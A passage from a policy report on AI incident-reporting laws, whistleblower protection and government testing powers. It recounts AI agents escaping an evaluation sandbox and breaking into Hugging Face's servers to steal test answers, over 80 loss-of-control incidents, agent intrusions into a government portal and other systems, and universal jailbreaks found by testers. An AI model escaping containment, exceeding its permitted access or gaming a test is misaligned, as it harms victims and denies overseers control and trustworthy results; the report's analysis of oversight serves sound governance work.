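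| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority able to act, such as the police | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
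| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline is a fifth of California's, but a short deadline matters only to a company that has decided to report. Penalties have more influence on that decision. In the example above, New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation lowers the chance of detection above which a company would report from 98% to 94%. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which lowers this threshold to 8%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and for a company that expects to pay a tenth of it, the threshold is 45%. Even so, of the laws in the table, only the EU's has a penalty of the same order as a developer's loss from bad publicity.

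California exempts reports from public-records requests. Companies therefore risk less by reporting, although the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027, the Office must also publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

### Hugging Face and the four categories

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging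 Face had found and stopped the break-in without help several days before OpenAI realised that its test was the source. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident to anyone. The three American states share a definition of a reportable incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The agents hurt nobody, and the financial damage was limited.

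The remaining category, the fourth, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents got round the restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but it isn't clear that this was deception. They may just have used every means available, and in July there was no public information on whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about tests is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest. An attack that did little damage is far from one that kills 50 people, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk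 somewhat.

The definition also serves its purpose badly, because a company must know whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it can tell whether it has to report. An investigation after the report should answer those questions. Even if OpenAI did have to report, the law required little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

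Whether an incident must be reported in the EU also depends on the harm it causes. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it applies only to incidents that count as "serious" under the Act, and the financial damage to Hugging Face may not have been enough to qualify. Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the European Commission had received reports from the companies, but it still had to ask them how many incidents there had been.

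OpenAI published its account anyway. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach and was investigating it, so OpenAI faced a high chance of exposure. Developers have much less incentive to disclose an incident when no outsider is likely to notice it. For instance, California says that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. In that case OpenAI was both the victim and the party responsible, and nobody else was in a position to report the incident.

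### The Australian portal

In another incident, in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data there. The Australian authorities were notified in September, and the BBC and the *New York Times* reported the intrusion on 23 September, at least twelve weeks after it happened.

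The delay does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. The company may have discovered the June intrusion only after the Hugging Face attack, when it began a wider review of what its models had done and said that it was notifying the organisations affected. If so, it could have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, which does not count the time before a company discovers an incident. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the July attack that its agents had escaped. A reporting duty only reaches signs that a company noticed and ignored, because it cannot report signs it missed.

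An earlier discovery might not have helped Australia. The agent injured nobody, so the intrusion would probably have fallen outside California's definition as well. If it had been reportable, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. SB 53 does not require that office to tell a foreign government, or developers to notify their victims. Data-breach laws usually require whoever holds the data to notify those affected, and the holder must first detect the intrusion.

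Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that in 2026 OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework that promised to lean towards transparency even when the company was unsure that an incident was significant. That threshold is lower than the one in any of the American laws, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

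### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and then issued subpoenas for information. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims under the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and of endangering the public by testing them without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

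According to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction does not mention any report under SB 53. So the state learned of the Hugging Face attack when the public did, and learned the scale of the problem by asking OpenAI.

Public descriptions of the number are already less precise than the complaint, which refers to losses of control. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as describing "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached a website it was supposed to avoid might count the same as one that broke into a database.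 Without details of each case, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were serious.

Bonta's office says it asked for those details and did not get them. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, containing only "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and the safeguards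 it had strengthened. In the replies that Myrow and the Associated Press reported, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80.

The attack is not in doubt, since OpenAI announced it. But the claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading and that the company obstructed the investigation are still allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

The state is asking for modest penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account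 of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled before trial.

The suit could make other developers less candid. OpenAI gave the state a number, and the state made it central to a lawsuit. A competitor with 80 incidents might conclude that it would have been safer not to count them. Bonta could reply that OpenAI is in court because of what its agents did and because it withheld the details. He could add that if he had ignored the admission, companies would learn that they can disclose a total and then stop. Both replies have some force. Under the self-reporting condition, an admission that leads to a lawsuit raises the penalty for reporting, while a subpoena that uncovers more incidents raises the expected penalty for concealment. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the court treats partial disclosure better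 or worse than silence.

### Wider triggers and near misses

Most proposals to improve incident reporting start with which incidents developers must report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should require developers to report any incident likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. This would include events that surprised the developer, events that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would still have to report deception and loss of control, but the requirement would no longer be limited to them. Governor Newsom took up the idea of broader reporting criteria in a September 2026 order.

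The present triggers leave out smaller incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five developers, cites press reports of AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If the reports are accurate, agents from more than one company did things that nobody had told them to do, and the harm in each case was well below the thresholds in the three state laws. A regulator that had received reports of all these incidents within a few weeks could have seen a pattern.

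A wider trigger adds to the burden of reporting, and a developer that is containing an attack has more urgent work than writing a long report. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a short notice at first and a full account after the company has dealt with the event. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency revise the triggers, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year, and investigate when a report leaves questions unanswered. They would set minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies can't avoid reports by avoiding the assessments.

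The information must also reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena object that some of the state laws limit what officials can share about a company's internal use of AI. A report of an incident that bears on national security might then stay with a state agency that has no power to act on it. The AI Act does allow the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU, if they first agree on how to protect it.

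Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

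NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share anything. An FAA rule bars the FAA from using the reports in its own enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an inadvertent violation in some other way, the pilot still avoids a fine or suspension if they filed a report within ten days of it and had no other violation in the previous five years.

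NASA's ability to handle so many reports is encouraging for AI, where there would be far fewer. If five developers each reported 100 incidents a year, the total would be half of one percent of what NASA handles. But anonymity would be much harder to preserve. A report about a missed altitude near Denver could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only a handful of companies could have written a report about hundreds of agents attacking a platform that hosts AI models. In both aviation and AI, voluntary reports are also a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

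### Protection for companies that report

NASA's system protects individuals, whereas the AI laws rely mainly on reports from companies. In 2024, Australia passed legislation that tried to give companies some protection when they tell the government about cyberattacks. A company affected by a cyber incident can give information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, a senior official who organises the government's response. Officials may use the information to deal with the incident, but they generally may not use it to enforce civil or regulatory law against the company, and in most proceedings a court cannot admit it as evidence against the company.

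Australians call this a "limited use" obligation because it falls short of immunity. The company is not legally worse off for reporting, but a regulator can still obtain the same facts through its own powers and act on them. Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million loss in the earlier example came from lawsuits that relied on the company's own report. Limited-use protection would remove that part, and the threshold for reporting would fall from 98% to 59%. The company would still lose the other $30 million because of how customers and the press react, which no rule of evidence can change.

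Australia's protection was designed mainly for the victims of attacks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have been asking for it as the company whose agents damaged Hugging Face. Legislators may still want to offer it, since OpenAI knew the most about what had gone wrong, but victims would reasonably object if the protection left them unable to prove their losses. A law could meet that objection by barring the regulator from using the company's report to impose a fine, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence.

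Leniency towards companies that report their own violations can let a company and a friendly official resolve a problem on paper while it continues, as happened in American aviation. The FAA waives fines for airlines that disclose their own violations promptly, before the agency finds out, and correct them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but its FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days afterwards. The public heard about this only because two FAA inspectors took it to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year.

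### Employees as a source

Whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing inside their own organisation, give a regulator information even when the company is unwilling to disclose it. They also make companies more willing to disclose, because a company has less to gain from hiding something it expects an employee to report.

Suppose that each employee who knows about an incident has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 employees know, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To reach the 98% threshold through whistleblowers alone, 77 employees would have to know. But if the company can report in confidence, with the one in ten chance of a leak, the threshold is only about 10%, and three employees are enough. Whistleblower protection and confidential reporting therefore work better together than either does alone. In practice, employees' decisions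 to report are not independent, because they talk to each other and share the same fears. A company can also reduce the number who know by confining bad news to a small team, which makes it easier to guess who reported.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or to use contracts that would stop them from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it and quarterly briefings for the company's directors and officers. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. Unless they are reporting a breach of the Act, these employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health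 or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the matter, but not disclosures to journalists.

An engineer at OpenAI who had seen agents escaping in June would have had some difficulty meeting these conditions, because the engineer would have had to connect the escapes to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but it helps only if the conduct is illegal. If the Hugging Face attack broke no reporting rule, an employee could not cite such a breach to gain that protection.

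In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people who work with AI developers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. Most employees of frontier developers work in the United States, though. They can use the channel, but if they were dismissed for doing so, they would probably find it difficult to rely on European employment law.

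The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. The ban on waivers follows a 2024 Vox report that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and possibly losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

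A coalition of state attorneys general has called on OpenAI to ensure that employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct are safe from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's complaint quotes public warnings from current and former OpenAI employees of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. But regulators can't learn from such general warnings which incidents occurred or where the logs are.

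### Paying for tips

Protection from dismissal does not reward an employee for speaking up, and most whistleblowers end up worse off. American securities law also pays them. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has given people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. In the 2023 financial year it received over 18,000 tips and made awards to 68 people. Most awards concern tips from earlier years, but the figures roughly indicate how much sorting such a programme requires.

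There is reasonable evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing and deter fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in health care, where a separate law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to the SEC programme with companies that similar state laws already covered, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Any such estimate is uncertain because researchers only see the frauds that somebody detects, but this one is probably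 too low, because a programme that produces more tips should also make more frauds visible.

Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little. A reward of 10% to 30% of a $1 million fine is $100,000 to $300,000, and an employee of a leading AI developer may hold shares worth many times that. The same percentages of EU-scale fines could produce rewards of tens of millions of dollars, but the EU's directive doesn't provide any. Large rewards could also lead employees to delay reporting an incident until it becomes more serious and would earn them more, or to copy files that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.

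Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty also fails to reward reports of near misses, because an incident that breaks no rule produces no fine. The government could instead pay a fixed sum for new, verifiable information about an AI incident, as software companies do when outsiders find flaws in their products. An engineer who saw an agent leave its sandbox could then be paid for reporting the escape without waiting for the agent to attack somebody.

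## Government powers to demand documents and test models

A government can question a developer or test its model without waiting for an incident report or a tip. The European Union has had the legal power to do both since 2 August 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on agreements with developers, but their test teams had about two years of experience by that date.

### Requests for documents in the EU

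The European Commission's AI Office has held compliance talks with the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, when those developers' duties under the AI Act began. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

The European Commission's first formal step is to request information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it ask for the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. For the models that pose the greatest risks, this includes risk assessments and records of incidents and cybersecurity. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.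 A developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it.

*Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Developers can be fined even if the violation was careless rather than deliberate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information, but the Act contains no such reduction for developers of general-purpose models.

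The penalty for incomplete answers closes a gap in the disclosure laws, because if the Commission asks a developer for all its test results, the developer breaks the law by leaving out the bad ones. What the developer must disclose therefore depends on how the Commission words its request. A company asked how it tests for safety can choose what to describe, but a company asked for every test of a given model between two dates, including abandoned tests, risks a fine for any omission.

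Neither Article 91 nor Article 92, which covers testing, lets officials search a developer's offices or interview its staff. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can do both when it investigates certain finished AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. To investigate the model itself, officials have to rely on what the company sends them or run their own tests.

### Testing a model against the developer's wishes

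*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission settled the details on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The most limited form of access is through an API, a connection for sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. The Commission can also demand the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, which could include early snapshots of the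 model and versions without safeguards.

The regulation also addresses ways a developer could spoil a test while appearing to cooperate. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the tests, since a company that could read the questions could train its next model on them. It can also set minimum speeds for testing. A test of 100 tasks, with ten two-hour attempts at each, involves 2,000 hours of attempts. It would take a little over eight days if the developer allowed ten sessions at once, but almost six weeks if it allowed only two.

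Even occasional testing makes it riskier to falsify documents. Suppose a developer reports the results of 40 tests and has falsified three of them. If the AI Office repeats ten of the 40 at random, the chance that it picks at least one false result is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38) ≈ 59%.

If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion were fined 3% of it, or €600 million, the average cost of falsifying a result could be as much as €350 million. This figure depends on repeat tests exposing false results, which is less certain when results vary between runs. Repeating the reported tests also can't reveal a test that the developer left out.

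Fines take time because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the developer can then go to court. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market.

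### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

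According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, testing by outsiders and the monitoring of models in use. It did not name the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. This gives companies a modest reason to talk to the AI Office, since those that had done so did not get one of these requests even if their summaries were late.

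Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates finished AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false reply. For models, Article 91 obliges the developer to answer even a simple request, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breakouts. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that it was not public whether the Commission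 had used simple requests or formal decisions.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think it does not apply here. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

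The scope of the exemption determines how early the Commission can learn about a hazard. If the exemption is as wide as the specialists think, the Commission can demand little information about a model before its release. If the official's reading is correct, the Commission can ask before release, but only after an escape that affects the EU.

No fine or finding of a violation has followed so far. According to Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

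### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided against it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release, down from up to 90 days in the draft.

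Tom's Hardware reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence.

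Some news reports, including PBS's, say the review takes place before a model's public release. Whether it takes place then or before release to partners matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners. A review timed to public release might never have happened, while a review before release to partners would have come before anyone outside the company used the model for its intended purpose.

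The benchmark's secrecy has a practical justification, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. But by August the administration had also not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders could not tell what a review involved or how officials would respond to a bad result. The first reported review was of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The threshold applies only to cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

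The software industry welcomed the order. TechTarget quotes Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, as saying that it "appropriately constructs a voluntary and phased approach". PBS notes that the 30-day review was shorter than some in the industry had expected, and that a longer one might have seemed too burdensome. Those who want stronger oversight can object that the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to stay out. The strength of this objection depends on what developers would lose by staying out. The order does not punish those that refuse, but they may still want the government's goodwill, since the government is a large customer and reportedly had a say in whether the EU could use Mythos.

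Testing by agreement had produced useful results before the order. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. OpenAI reported in a September 2025 post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

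CAISI does not need a company's permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American models it tested. Neither Article 92 nor an executive order would have helped much with that evaluation, but a government would still need the developer's cooperation to learn how the model was trained.

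### What AISI gets by agreement

AISI has no power to compel a developer either. Developers give it access voluntarily, partly because its testers find weaknesses that the developers can then fix. According to OpenAI's post, AISI received versions of OpenAI's models that do not refuse dangerous requests, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. This is much more access than a paying customer gets. In return, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

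Working with several developers also lets AISI compare how long their safeguards last against the same attackers, which a single developer can rarely do. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

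AISI did not name the two models, so the public learned that some safeguards were much better than others, but not which ones. AISI may have withheld the names because its access depends on developers' agreement, and a developer whose model did badly in tests could decline to supply the next one. The omission matters less to the British government, which presumably knows the names, than to foreign regulators and customers.

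Testing can itself be dangerous. A test of hacking ability requires a capable model, often with its safeguards off, and the model may try to leave the test environment. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, speaking to the scientific panel on 9 October, listed loss-of-control incidents that included some at independent organisations that evaluate models. In August 2026, AISI published a report on an incident in its own testing. A government that tests models needs the same containment and monitoring it would expect of a developer, and should report its own failures.

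### New bodies in New York and Australia

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will begin supervising frontier developers when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The department has long supervised companies that know more than it does. It charges banks and insurers for the cost of examining them, so its income is steadier than that of an agency that depends on an annual budget. But assessing a safety framework requires different skills from reading a balance sheet. The state's planned evaluation centre could help if its staff can test the claims developers make.

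Australia has started by building expertise. In late 2025 the government committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test advanced systems and advise existing regulators. Such an institute can advise a regulator on what information to request, but if it has no powers of its own, it depends on the regulator to demand that information from developers.

### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

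| Arrangement | What the government gets | How soon | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for documents (Article 91) | Existing documents and written answers | By the deadline in the request | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU evaluation (Article 92) | The model, and possibly its weights, source code and everything employees can use | Usually after documents have proved insufficient | The same fine |
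| US review (Executive Order 14409) | Access to models above a cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order provides no penalty |
| UK testing by AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes including versions without safeguards | Often before release | No legal penalty |

Voluntary access has so far been faster than formal demands. AISI tested Mythos months before the Commission could demand access to any model. The Commission asked its detailed questions about the July incidents only in October, and was still assessing the answers afterward. Some of this delay came from starting up and should not recur. But formal requests are slow by design, because a company facing a large fine needs time to answer accurately and a chance to object.

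Voluntary access is weak because the developer decides when it ends. AISI and ENISA did not get the newest version of Mythos, and neither could go to court over it. The developer also chooses what to offer, so if it expects a test to go badly, it can offer an older model, a shorter test or nothing. The results then come disproportionately from models that their developers expected to do well.

A legal power can improve voluntary cooperation even if the government never uses it. With Article 92 in force, a developer that declines to cooperate may face a compulsory test on terms the Commission sets, instead of no test at all. For example, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that, while access to Mythos was still on offer, Virkkunen said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. ENISA's negotiations over Mythos had succeeded by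 September. The approaching deadline may have helped, though the reported need for American approval could explain the timing just as well.

Compulsion can also make a developer less helpful. During a voluntary test, its engineers may explain a strange result or suggest a better way to elicit a dangerous ability. A company threatened with a fine is more likely to send every answer through its lawyers, who have good reason to answer only what was asked. The Commission's preference for trying dialogue first therefore makes sense, as long as developers believe it will use its powers if dialogue fails.

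### Staff, computers and secrets

A regulator that can demand the weights of a frontier model gains little unless it has people who can test the model. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the office had to supervise eight frontier developers, it would have five safety staff for each, and they would also have to write guidance, read incident reports and prepare legal cases. Politis reports in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that the Commission was recruiting as enforcement began. In 2025 the AI Office also opened a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to develop and run tests of risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

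Britain has spent more than the United States on its institute. AISI's website has put its funding at £66 million a year, while Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the American institute that became CAISI. The figures are not strictly comparable, since CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST and classified testing has its own budgets. Still, the difference in funding helps explain why AISI was the first European authority to test Mythos.

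Pay is a particular difficulty in hiring. AISI's job advertisements have offered researchers packages of up to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a large allowance for technical skills. That is generous for a British official but a fraction of what a leading developer may pay the same person. AISI has nevertheless hired senior people from the industry, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some researchers will accept less money to work on public safety or to see models from several companies, but a regulator can't assume there are enough of them.

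Computing power matters more when a regulator wants to test a model independently than when the developer runs it. A regulator with its own machines can test a model without showing the developer what it is doing. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

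A regulator that holds the weights also risks having them stolen, and a thief could run the model with its safeguards removed. The regulator can reduce this risk by testing on the developer's servers, which the Commission's regulation permits, and asking for the weights only when a test requires them. But the developer controls those servers and may be able to see what the testers do, even if the law requires it to switch off its logs.

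Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI developers, as Martino Lena mentions. The model weights would stay with the developers, and officials could watch the developers' work as well as its results. But officials who spend months with a company's engineers could come to share the company's view of which risks matter.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. It can happen without bribery, because a tester may hope for a job at the developer or need its goodwill to see the next model. When the Commission appoints outside experts to run its tests, it must consider any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, staff or resources, but such ties do not automatically exclude them. A stricter rule might leave the Commission short of testers, because many people who can test frontier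 models learned how by working for, or with, the companies that build them.

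## How much access an outside auditor needs

A regulator with too few testers can rely on an audit, an examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims by someone outside the company. How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. One auditor may only be able to put questions to a finished model, while another can also inspect its weights, read the company's test records and interview its engineers. If both report that they found nothing dangerous, the regulator should give much more weight to the second report.

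### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into types that later proposals have largely kept. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers the model's internal workings, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output), and also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, source code, documents and internal test results.

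| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
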